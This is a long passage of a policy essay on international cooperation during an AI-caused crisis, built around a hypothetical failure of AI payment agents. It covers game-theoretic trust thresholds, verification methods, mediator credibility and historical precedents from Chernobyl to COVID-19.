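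These changes reduce the trust that governments need, but verification would replace trust altogether only if the threshold fell to zero. For that to happen, S would have to rise as high as P, so that disclosing alone is no worse than joint silence.

Shared danger is also less reliable than the table suggests. If B discloses and A withholds, nobody manages the crisis properly then either, so S may fall along with P. With P = 1 and S = −1, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3 again, so the greater danger has not changed it. Greater danger helps only if a government that discloses alone still benefits. B's warning might, for example, let its own firms and country C disconnect in time. Jervis considers the best situation to be one in which a state loses little from being exploited but suffers greatly in the long run if cooperation breaks down.

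The danger must also be mutual. If A has a separate payment system that the agents cannot reach, its P stays at 2 and its threshold at 2/3, whatever happens to B. Jervis warned that a state that loses little when cooperation fails gives others little assurance that it will behave well.

### Working with a partner you do not trust

A confidence-building measure is a limited arrangement, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that makes parties who do not trust each other less likely to misread each other. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told Lim and Kok that the proposed US–China notification system could serve as one and was easily achievable, but he questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively.

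Such measures can change a party's decision even if neither side becomes more trustworthy. In the case where A moves first, A put the chance that B was trustworthy at 0.60 and expected B to mistake one honest disclosure in five for a trick. Disclosing was then worth 1.92 to A, and staying silent was worth 2. If a standard form of warning and a caller B knows reduce those mistakes to one in twenty, disclosing is worth 4 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 2.28, and A warns B.

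Governments can also proceed in small reciprocal steps. Suppose A and B each share a tenth of what they know, and share the rest only if the other has done the same. If B turns out to be untrustworthy, A has exposed a tenth of its information and can still keep the other nine tenths to itself. At p = 0.60, A can expect

0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.12

from trying, against 2.06 from holding back throughout. Trying remains slightly better even when A puts the chance at 10%. The catch is that a patient exploiter would return the first favour to get at the rest. A also needs to know what it has received in exchange, and Keohane and Martin stress that reciprocity depends on reliable information of this kind. B could send A a tenth of its records that contains nothing useful.

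Where competition keeps companies from sharing information, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or aggregated reports as a short-term substitute. B could tell A that eleven banks failed on the same type of instruction before noon, without naming them. That leaves A less to exploit, which raises S. Such a report would help engineers recognise a pattern, but B could not use it to trace a missing payment from one bank to another. Anonymity would also do little to protect a company known to be the only seller of such agents. The same paper proposes that third parties watch how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books. This needs no permission from A, but it shows only what is visible from outside.

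A more thorough approach is to design the whole arrangement on the assumption that trust will fail. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) draws this lesson from the history of telecommunications. Twenty countries agreed on common telegraph rules in Paris in 1865 and built their network on the assumption that they would go on cooperating. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 it intercepted a secret German telegram that had travelled over lines it controlled. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively surveillance programmes had exploited the openness of the internet.

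After Snowden's disclosures, governments and companies stayed connected to one another but moved faster towards "zero-trust" designs, which check identities continuously, encrypt messages from end to end and treat every part of a network as possibly compromised. Faveri and colleagues conclude that AI arrangements should likewise be designed on the assumption that trust will break down, and use verification to keep working when it does.

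In the payments case, the company's servers could send B's central bank a short cryptographic fingerprint of each log as they write it. B could not read the log from the fingerprint, but if anyone edited the log afterwards, the two would no longer match. B's analysts would have to drop their objection that A had six hours to tamper with the evidence. They still would not know whether the log was complete when the servers wrote it. Zero-trust networks have a similar weakness, since they can verify who sent a message but not whether the sender is lying. Faveri and colleagues concede that countries need some basic trust to agree on the shared standards.

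### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Somebody has to build these arrangements in advance, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the major powers will do it in normal times. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate it at home. China cannot accept checks that expose confidential training processes or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, to outsiders. They argue that a severe crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction worse for both countries than coordination, which lowers P in the game. A highly visible crisis can also weaken those who would normally block an agreement, but only until attention moves on.

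A good outcome depends on four factors, which the paper draws from the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. The first is framing, which affects what governments can justify. If ministers in A and B present the payments failure as a danger to every country that uses such agents, they can take steps that one company's software fault would not warrant. Second, somebody needs authority that others accept as legitimate, or the response will stall. The paper proposes giving a formal role in crises to AI security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. Third, decisions need existing pathways, such as legal powers, forums and emergency procedures, because crises speed up the use of these mechanisms but rarely create them. Fourth, incentives must stay aligned after the emergency, or governments will undo what they agreed.

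According to the paper, these factors make cooperation most likely in crises whose harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers alike, in fields where technical experts already have standing and governments already coordinate. The payments failure would qualify if A's economy suffered as much as B's, but an incident of disputed origin that hurt only B would not.

To prepare for a crisis, governments would draft treaties now and keep them until a crisis creates demand for them. Each draft would settle the treaty's scope, main obligations and wording, and outline how to manage compliance. It would be modular, so governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis, and it would rely on existing enforcement mechanisms where possible. The harder questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty could wait until governments decide to bring the treaty into force. Governments could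 also agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that a breach triggers a planned response. For instance, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, governments would start reporting the threat to one another.

The paper's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. Informal discussions alongside the official negotiations let governments try out positions without committing to them.

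This precedent supports only part of the thesis. The finished draft saved time, but governments were not responding to a sudden disaster when they met in Kigali. They were also amending a treaty in force since the 1980s, and AI has no comparable treaty.

The thesis is also mainly about the rules that governments write after a crisis. A treaty that A and B sign the following spring does not help the firms that could not pay wages on Friday. The contacts that officials made while drafting it might have helped if they had been in place that Friday.

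### What inspectors would need to see

The reworked game treats verification as free. In reality, checks expose secrets, and the party that discloses bears this cost whether or not the other side reciprocates. Suppose the secrets are worth k. With verification in place, R falls from 4 to 4 − k and S from 1 to 1 − k, so the threshold becomes

p* = (1 + k) / ((1 − k) + (1 + k)) = (1 + k) / 2.

At k = 1/3, the threshold returns to 2/3, so verification does not reduce the trust A and B need. At k = 1/2, the threshold rises to 3/4, and they would need more trust with the inspectors than without them.

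The technical literature suggests that k could be large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that many methods need substantial access to data centres. Its most promising option for monitoring everything a model does is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from subverting the monitoring. It advises countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other computing, so that inspectors see less unrelated information.

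Cryptography might lower k. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data behind it. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the leading proofs still required enormous amounts of extra computing in early 2025 and did not hide a model's architecture. The paper describes confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data while processing it, as more promising, but this works only if both sides trust the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to remove that requirement by recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI computers. The method yields raw evidence of what the cluster did, but someone still has to judge whether the declared work was permitted, and the method cannot find undeclared computers.

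An AI inspector could eventually read the secret material and report only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as promising, but only if AI systems become capable and safe enough. A and B would also first have to agree on which system to trust.

Most of this research concerns treaties that would restrict AI development, where a party that cheats has months to hide a data centre and a strong motive to do so. The questions in a crisis are often narrower. B wants to know which agents sent which instructions on a single Friday, and the company could show it the relevant logs without revealing the model's weights. China's objection is therefore a bigger obstacle to a treaty than to an exchange of evidence in an emergency. But B will also want to know whether A's intelligence service was behind the failure, and logs can't rule that out.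 Xiao notes that the complexity and opacity of AI make intentions especially hard to verify. B would still have to rely on trust for the question that matters most in avoiding a wrongful accusation.

### Too little time, and rules written by a few

The payments crisis also leaves little time for checking. If B sent inspectors to A's data centre on Friday morning, they would arrive after the damage was done. Only checks that were already running, such as the log fingerprints, would be quick enough, and A and B would need to have agreed on those before the crisis.

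Xiao explains why China might not agree. Western governments often assume that rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more commonly treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. When distrust is deep, Beijing often sees more risk than benefit in formal cooperation on a sensitive technology. Xiao thinks AI is beginning to change this attitude because its dangers cross borders so easily. If the change is slow, Beijing may refuse the preparations that would let it manage with less trust.

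Haste can also produce bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that past crises often led to governance of some kind, but not reliably to good governance. After the 2008 financial crisis, poorer economies that it had hurt had little influence on the new rules. Keohane warned more generally that governments can use international institutions to pursue narrow interests, and that such institutions do not necessarily make the world as a whole better off.

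Treaties drafted in advance could add to the problem, because whoever writes them has an advantage when nobody has time to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues want poorer countries to get help in preparing for crises, partly so that other countries do not exclude them. But they also suggest starting with rapid-response teams from allied countries, which could build on groups such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Xiao already complains that some countries are writing AI rules through their alliances and leaving China out. If A and C produced a finished treaty on the Monday after the payments failure, B might well see it as an attempt to exploit the emergency.

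Wilkinson and colleagues reply that their approach is "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments, institutions and companies to agree on a common solution beforehand, and they claim only that preparation may improve the odds of a good response. This is a fair answer to critics who would rather have an agreement now, since they must show how to get Washington and Beijing to accept one. The approach is less convincing as a way around the deadlock, because governments would still have to settle a draft's main obligations in advance. They could leave enforcement for later, but China's refusal to open its models to outsiders is a dispute about enforcement. A and B might then have to argue about inspections while their banks are failing.

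## Competing views on who should stand between the parties

Two governments, A and B, might settle an argument about inspections more easily if engineers who worked for neither did the inspecting. B could believe their findings, and A could show them records that it would never send to B. The engineers would be acting as an intermediary, a third party that carries information, checks facts, convenes talks or coordinates help between parties that will not deal with each other directly. Researchers disagree about who should do this in an AI crisis. Some favour an international organisation, others a team from allied countries or informal talks among experts. There is also a case for having no intermediary.

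### What an intermediary could do on the Friday

In the payments failure, A's company saw the contradictory instructions, and the central banks of B and C saw payments fail. An intermediary that received confidential reports from all three could connect the instructions to the failed payments before noon, without showing B the company's customer list or telling A which of B's banks were down.

Its engineers could then check the company's account against the logs. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States rely on the agency to verify that they comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they accept its inspectors only as long as they do not see it as one government's tool.

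An intermediary might also have the authority to declare an emergency, and a declaration can change what governments expect of each other. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares the arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics and failures of critical infrastructure. All of them include advance promises to notify, compatible procedures and permanent venues for coordination. Deadlines for reporting an outbreak also create common knowledge, in that every government has the warning and knows that the others have it. In the assurance game, this could make each side think the other is more likely to act. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the danger threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. A and B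 would at least know from a declaration that others considered the threshold crossed.

The intermediary could convene a call at 13:00, so that neither A nor B has to ask for one. It could also match offers of engineers and computing power to the countries that need them.

Finally, an intermediary can let a government accept a finding without yielding to a rival. If B's finance minister reconnects the banks because A says it is safe, his opponents will accuse him of taking A's orders. He can do so on an international body's advice with less embarrassment. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) attribute the appeal of such bodies to their centralisation (permanent staff and procedures) and their independence from individual members. Abbott and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that states accept help more readily from the International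 Monetary Fund or the World Bank than from a former colonial power.

### Steering companies without commanding them

No international organisation could order A's company to switch off its agents. Abbott and colleagues think that an organisation without such authority can still govern through orchestration. It finds third parties that already share its goal, enlists those willing to help and supports them with money, guidance or public approval. In delegation, a government or organisation appoints an agent to act on its behalf, monitors it and can dismiss it. An orchestrator cannot control its partners in this way, so it has to choose them for their goals and accept the abilities they have.

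In an AI crisis, the organisation might enlist an association of cloud providers, a university laboratory that can interpret agent logs and a few central banks. It could give them a common reporting form, pay for on-call staff and endorse their findings. These partners would then approach A's company, whose engineers might answer other engineers sooner than a diplomat.

Such a network is also easier to set up than a treaty body, because governments that might veto a new mandate may not notice the network until it is working. The World Health Organization built its networks for sharing outbreak information this way, although some member states wanted to remain the only source of such reports.

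Orchestration tends to fail when partners must risk heavy losses. A's company would invite lawsuits by handing over logs that prove its fault, and the organisation's approval would hardly make up for that. Abbott and colleagues consider delegation better for such tasks because it allows payment and threats, but only A's government can threaten the company. The willing partners may also be too weak to help. Orchestration by the United Nations then becomes "bluewashing", a pretence of action. Abbott and colleagues reply that where delegation is impossible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all.

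Mengesha proposes getting companies to commit to their responses before a crisis. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for them. Each plan would specify the filer's actions, what triggers them and the resources it will commit. The authority could keep the plans confidential, point out gaps between them and make companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. Companies have reason to resist because vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and most of the benefit of a good plan goes to others.

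Another objection is that governments may refuse to involve an organisation when they most need one. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* analyses a formal model in which states delegate to international organisations only if their interests are sufficiently close and they face little uncertainty about each other's preferences. States in the model also misrepresent their preferences to pull the common policy towards the outcome they want. If this is right, A and B would agree on a strong organisation only when they hardly needed one. But the model is about coordinating policy choices, and A and B might let a secretariat compare two lists of failed payments without letting it decide anything for them.

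### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

The case for an international organisation depends on parties believing a neutral source more readily than a biased one. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that parties are more likely to believe a biased source about one important kind of message.

Kydd's examples are two attempts to persuade a government that its opponent would fight. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate. He sympathised with Britain but believed an honest broker must be neutral. His envoy told the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight, and Galtieri replied that they would not. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept a settlement in Kosovo. Russia had warned Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground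 attack seriously, and Kydd thinks Milošević believed the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, so the mediator was not the only difference between the two cases.

A simplified version of the argument applies to the payments failure. Suppose B threatens to ban all of A's AI companies unless A has the agents switched off worldwide. A would lose 4 by switching them off and 10 from a ban. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is serious, so its expected loss from refusing is 3, and it refuses.

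An intermediary with its own sources in B now forms an opinion that is right 80% of the time. If A learns that the intermediary thinks B is serious, A's estimate rises to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

If the intermediary thinks B is serious, A's expected loss from refusing is 6.3, so A gives in. If the intermediary thinks B is bluffing, A's estimate of the probability that B is serious falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and A refuses. Honest advice therefore cuts the chance of a ban from 30% to 6%, because a ban follows only if B is serious and the intermediary wrongly thinks B is bluffing.

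But a neutral intermediary that cares only about preventing a ban has no reason to be honest. Whatever it believes, it can prevent the ban by telling A that B is serious. A understands this and ignores the advice, so the chance of a ban goes back to 30%.

If the intermediary has some sympathy for A, it feels a fraction w of A's loss from switching off the agents, and it loses 10 from a ban as well. When it thinks B is bluffing, it loses about 1 by telling the truth, since a 10% chance of a ban remains, and 4w by giving a false warning, so it tells the truth if w is at least 0.24. When it thinks B is serious, it loses 4w by telling the truth and 6.3 by lying, so it tells the truth if w is no more than 1.58.

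| Sympathy for A (w) | Advice if it thinks B is bluffing | Advice if it thinks B is serious | Does A believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give in | Give in | No |
| 1 | Hold out | Give in | Yes |
| 2 | Hold out | Hold out | No |

In Kydd's own model, A chooses how much to concede. With his illustrative values, the mediator is credible if w is between about 0.78 and 1.38, where 1 means it cares about the issue as much as the party it advises does.

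Kydd argues that B may accept an intermediary who favours A. Even a bluffing B will accept if other governments would take refusal as a sign that it has something to hide. A B that is serious needs somebody A will believe, just as NATO wanted a mediator who was close to Serbia. Such people are hard to find, because those who know B's intentions well are often B's friends. Haig understood the British through long association with them, but Kydd thinks this made him useless to the Argentines.

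Kydd suggests two possible exceptions. A neutral mediator might tell the truth to protect its reputation, if others can check its statements later. It might also be credible about technical facts that neither side is sure of. A neutral laboratory could therefore be believed when it explains why the agents failed, but it could have much more trouble convincing A that B will carry out its threat.

The question of whether the failure was sabotage is an intermediate case, because A's government may already know the answer. If an international organisation would call any incident an accident to keep the peace, B learns nothing from hearing it call this one an accident.

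Many organisations also depend on powerful members for money, or on companies for data. Suppose a body gets most of its funds from A. If it finds A at fault, B can believe it, because the finding could cost the body money. A finding that clears A carries less weight, but it can still help. In the earlier example, a fault that looked like sabotage raised B's suspicion of A from 10% to 36%, just over the limit of one third for cooperation. Suppose the body always reports a real accident as an accident, but would also describe half of all real sabotage that way. After it reports an accident, B's suspicion falls to

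(0.36 × 0.5) / (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22,

and B can cooperate again. If the body would cover up nine cases of sabotage in ten, the suspicion would fall only to about one third.

Dependence on a company for data may be worse. Kydd points out that a party with a reason to bluff to its opponent has the same reason to bluff to a mediator. If the company would edit its logs before showing them to B, it would also edit them before showing them to the body. Even honest staff at the body could then mislead B. The body therefore needs some information that the company does not control, such as the banks' own payment records.

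Neutrality can also alienate every side. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic organisations that refused to take sides. According to Abbott and colleagues, people on every side of the ethnic divide despised these groups, and the donors could have raised the groups' standing only by encouraging them to take sides.

### Teams from allied countries

If bias is tolerable, allies have practical advantages over a new global body. Chatham House suggests that teams of technical experts from allied countries' AI security institutes, hosted by the institutes' international network, could diagnose a threat, limit escalation and help coordinate the response. The institutes already test models together, and their agreements with leading companies give them access that other bodies lack. Some of their governments also share intelligence. Chatham House thinks a formal international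 organisation for AI crises may be feasible one day, but considers the network a better place to start in the current climate.

Speed is a large part of the appeal. Chatham House expects consensus-based multilateral forums to be too slow during an emergency, although they can settle common terms and red lines beforehand. At 10:00 on the Friday of the payments failure, a new international team would still be negotiating access. Specialists from A and C might already be reading the company's logs by then if A's institute had a prior agreement with the company and C's staff had the necessary clearance.

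B, however, has little reason to believe A's friends when they report an accident. By Kydd's reasoning, the team could persuade A to switch off the agents but is badly placed to reassure B. The team might also give its own members the patch first. Joint findings by allies can show unity without persuading the state they accuse. For example, the UK and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024, and Chatham House values their statement as a sign of a united front.

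Defenders of allied teams can answer that B does not have to believe the team to benefit from its work. If the team gets the agents switched off by noon, B's banks stop receiving false instructions. This reply is strong when the fault and the remedy are both in A, but it does not help if the team needs records from B or if B is about to retaliate.

Membership could also be wider than "allied" suggests. Chatham House suggests building on the EU and ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) as well as the G7 and the Five Eyes. It would also like an inclusive body, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI or a stronger network of institutes, to audit afterwards what prevention had achieved. B might accept that body's review more readily than an allied team's first report, but the review would come too late to stop a wrongful accusation on Friday night.

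### Informal talks and neutral hosts

Officials and engineers from A and B could get to know each other before a crisis without any organisation to represent them. Informal diplomacy uses flexible meetings, open to people outside government, to build contacts and trust. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) find that governments prefer informal intergovernmental bodies to formal ones when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Ambiguity might be useful in the payments case, because an engineer from B could mention at a workshop that the country's backup system is unreliable without B's government having admitted anything.

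Middle powers, countries with diplomatic influence but without the largest AI companies, could host such meetings. Singapore, for example, hosted the 2025 conference that led to the first Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. With such a host, A and B do not have to decide who visits whom. The host does not need to be neutral on every issue, as long as both governments are willing to send people there.

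For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts how informal diplomacy could help. They combined a literature review with surveys and interviews, using Latin America as their main case and African Union members for comparison. The 17 respondents to their general survey included diplomats, technical experts, company staff and academics, and 12 had advisory roles.

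Respondents rated academics and researchers highest on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, with an average of 3.67 out of 5, and companies lowest, with 2.54. They considered capacity-building, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk the most feasible areas for cooperation, and sharing computing power or details of advanced models the least feasible. A scheme for reporting the payments failure would therefore have better prospects than one that required the company to disclose details of its model.

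The Latin American respondents were less positive about informal diplomacy. A third rated the effectiveness of informal channels at 2 out of 5, and a further 11% rated it at 1. These percentages would fit a group of only nine people, so one person's answer could change them noticeably. One interviewee defended such dialogues as "small pieces within a larger process" that help officials correct details of regulation they might otherwise have missed. Such help in preparing rules is not evidence that an informal contact would pass on a warning in an emergency.

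Ebner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be unrepresentative. African experts were especially hard to recruit, companies and women were underrepresented, and many respondents skipped the open questions. The project shows which proposals a small group of specialists considers realistic, but it did not try to establish causal relationships, so whether informal diplomacy works remains an open question.

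The weakness of informal talks is that the people who trust each other may have no power to act. Some experts complained that companies send policy or diplomatic staff to these meetings instead of the engineers who design AI systems. If the engineers attended, A's central bank might at least know whom to call at 10:00, but the company's lawyers could still forbid that person to answer.

Accountability is a further problem. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) argues that governments often choose informal bodies to let officials in powerful states keep their autonomy and to help politicians get around opponents at home, rather than mainly because these bodies solve problems better. Some autonomy is useful in an emergency, because B's central bankers may have only an hour to decide whether to share their list of failed banks. But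 if they agree to hide the incident from the public, parliament may never learn who made that decision. Governments could reduce this risk by authorising the contacts in advance and reviewing the conversations afterwards.

### Dealing directly

Direct contact between the parties lets the people who can act talk to each other. Every additional office between them takes time to brief and might leak sensitive information, such as a list of failed banks. Chatham House supports emergency back-channels between decision-makers, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also urges companies to expand their emergency channels to governments.

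Kydd's theory partly supports direct dealing. Plain talk works well when both parties want to coordinate, because neither has a reason to mislead the other, as when two people choose a meeting place. Once A and B have decided to cooperate, they can agree on a time to switch off the agents without anyone's help.

They may need help before that point. In the assurance game, a government that plans to withhold its information still prefers the other side to disclose, because it then gets T = 3 instead of P = 2. A would therefore promise to share its logs whether or not it meant to, so the promise alone should not change B's estimate. An intermediary that passes on the promise helps only if it can also check the logs, has its own sources or can penalize A for breaking its word.

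Critics also worry that smaller countries will be left out. Ebner and colleagues say important AI decisions are shifting from multilateral forums to bilateral deals, including deals between governments and AI companies, and recommend multilateral incident reporting as a correction. If A and B settle the payments failure between themselves, they might agree to restore each other's banks first and say nothing to smaller countries whose banks use the same agents. A and B could answer that these countries also benefit when the agents stop, and that a meeting of every affected country would have delayed the decision. The need for speed justifies leaving the smaller countries out of the first call, but A and B should still warn them later that day.

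Strong states have often sought outside approval even when they could act alone. According to *Coercion through IOs*, the United States obtained endorsements from the UN Security Council, NATO or both for virtually every military intervention between 1990 and the paper's publication. Military force raises questions of legitimacy that a software repair does not. But if A's engineers needed to change software in B's banks, B's government would have to explain to its public why it had let a rival in, and an invitation from an international body would make the decision easier to defend.

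## Whether mistrust decided the outcome of earlier crises

Governments have depended on rivals and private companies for facts in real emergencies. Four of the best documented are Chernobyl in 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. If trust decides the outcome, governments that distrusted each other should have cooperated least. Wilkinson and colleagues give less weight to trust than to whether a crisis harms the major powers alike, whether institutions are already in place and whether everyone agrees on the cause. The emergency response and the rules that follow it are separate outcomes, because governments can respond badly and still write good rules afterwards.

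### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On Monday morning, a radiation alarm went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then worked out that the wind had carried radioactive particles from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked about it in Moscow but learned nothing. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS admitted in a few sentences that there had been an accident.

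Theorists of mistrust would expect this silence from a government that thought its rivals would exploit the news. But Moscow also kept the facts from its own citizens, and it let the May Day parade go ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor. Fear of the West cannot explain that, so habitual secrecy and fear of embarrassment at home probably mattered as well.

The Soviet government became more open over the following months. It let the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, fly over the plant in early May and agreed to send the agency daily radiation readings. In late August, Soviet scientists gave hundreds of foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account of the accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's member states adopted two conventions, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed that day.

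The first convention requires a government to notify other countries promptly, directly or through the IAEA, if a serious radioactive release may reach them, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The second lets a government ask others for help. They must quickly say whether they can give it, but they are free to refuse. Both conventions are still in force.

Wilkinson and colleagues credit this partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a threat to human life that nobody could ignore. It also helped that negotiators could build on the agency's voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting accidents, published in 1985. This is a better precedent for drafting agreements in advance than the Kigali Amendment, because here governments did use existing texts after a sudden disaster.

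Trust was still low, but it may have been rising. A defender of the trust explanation could point out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had met in Geneva the previous November, and that the August account was a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes. However, the conventions required little of governments. They gave nobody a right to inspect a reactor, set no deadline in hours and left governments free to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A government that kept its word while others broke theirs would have lost very little, so in the assurance game S was close to P and the trust threshold was low.

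The August account was also less complete than it seemed. In it, Soviet officials mainly blamed the plant's operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. The IAEA's expert advisers relied on these officials, who had the most to hide, and largely accepted their explanation in 1986. The advisers gave the design much more weight in a revised report in 1992.

The notification duty has proved weak when a government prefers to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, which most analysts traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no government has admitted to the release. The levels in Europe were harmless, however, so the case did not test the convention under pressure.

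### The financial crisis of 2007–08

The financial crisis began with losses on American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Banks could not tell which other banks held the bad loans. Like the buyers in Keohane's used-car example, they became wary, and they stopped lending to one another.

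European banks had large debts in dollars, which their own central banks could not print. From December 2007, the US Federal Reserve therefore gave other central banks dollars in exchange for their own currencies, under agreements to reverse the trade later. By the end of October 2008, it had these arrangements, known as swap lines, with 14 central banks. Each foreign central bank chose which of its own banks to lend to and took the loss if one failed to repay, so the Federal Reserve did not have to trust those commercial banks or know much about them.

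On 8 October 2008, six major central banks, including those of the United States, the euro area and Britain, cut interest rates together. China's central bank cut its rates the same day. China was a geopolitical rival of the United States, but it held a great deal of American debt and sold goods to American consumers.

Friendly governments were not always so considerate. At the end of September, Ireland had guaranteed its own banks' deposits and most of their debts without warning its neighbours, which gave British savers a reason to move their money there. On the day of the joint rate cut, Britain used powers in an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. Britain and Iceland were NATO allies, but each put its own depositors first when there was not enough money to repay everyone.

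The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil, met for the first time that November. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) out of an older and narrower forum. The FSB cannot compel its members to act. It monitors risks, coordinates national regulators and publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Most major financial centres, including the American and Chinese ones, also follow the Basel III rules on bank capital, which regulators wrote after the crisis.

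These arrangements have lasted almost 20 years, although advanced economies dominated the bodies that wrote the rules and poorer countries had little say. Access to emergency dollars was also selective. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore got swap lines, but Iceland asked for one and did not get it.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the cooperation to harm to all the major economies, a cause that experts understood, existing institutions, and officials with the power to act quickly. The first two points need qualifying. Harm was widespread but far from equal. China's and Brazil's banks did not collapse, and both economies suffered mainly because trade and investment fell. Regulators understood how financial panics spread in general but had very little idea where the losses were.

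The institutional explanation is stronger, but it is hard to separate from trust. Central bankers had met regularly in Basel for decades and knew one another well. A governor who took a colleague's word about dollar shortages in October 2008 was relying on both an institution and personal trust. These officials could believe one another about bank funding whatever their foreign ministries thought, which is consistent with Hardin's account of trust.

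### WannaCry, 2017

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began to encrypt files on computers and demand payment in bitcoin. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness it exploited in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst affected. The attack disrupted about a third of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Ambulances went to other hospitals, and staff could not open patient records. Some trusts switched off their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. The attack eventually cost the NHS £92 million and, by one estimate, cost about $8 billion worldwide.

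Security companies led the first response and shared what they found with the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government body less than a year old. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this exchange as informal but fast and effective. That evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. He did not need anyone's permission, and no government had to persuade another to act.

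The cooperation looks less impressive when the period before the attack is included. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the attackers had used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and he criticised governments for hoarding software flaws instead of reporting them to the companies that could fix them. On his account, the most damaging failure to share information was between the US government and an American company, well before the first hospital lost its files.

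Finding out who was responsible took much longer than finding out how to stop the program. The United States, Britain and several other governments publicly blamed North Korea in December, seven months later, when the attack was long over. North Korea denied it. A dispute about who is to blame therefore need not delay containment if engineers know what to switch off or repair. In the payments failure, B could disconnect its banks at noon based on the company's logs and leave the question of sabotage for the following week.

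Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues think this was because no international institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. UN members had already endorsed norms for state behaviour online in 2015, and the attack on hospitals helped to clarify what governments should treat as off limits. One man stopped the attack in an evening, which may also have reduced demand for a treaty.

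WannaCry provides little evidence about trust between rivals, because the affected countries did not need North Korea's help to recover, and most of the people who shared information were engineers with no reason to exploit one another.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on its member states for news of outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report serious events to it within 24 hours, as Think Global Health, an online magazine, explains. WHO can also pick up unofficial reports, but it must then ask the government concerned to confirm them, and it cannot send inspectors without permission.

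On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases. WHO asked for details the next day and received some on 3 January. On 11 January, scientists in Shanghai published the new virus's genome without waiting for official permission, which allowed foreign laboratories to design tests. Vaccine developers began work within days. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

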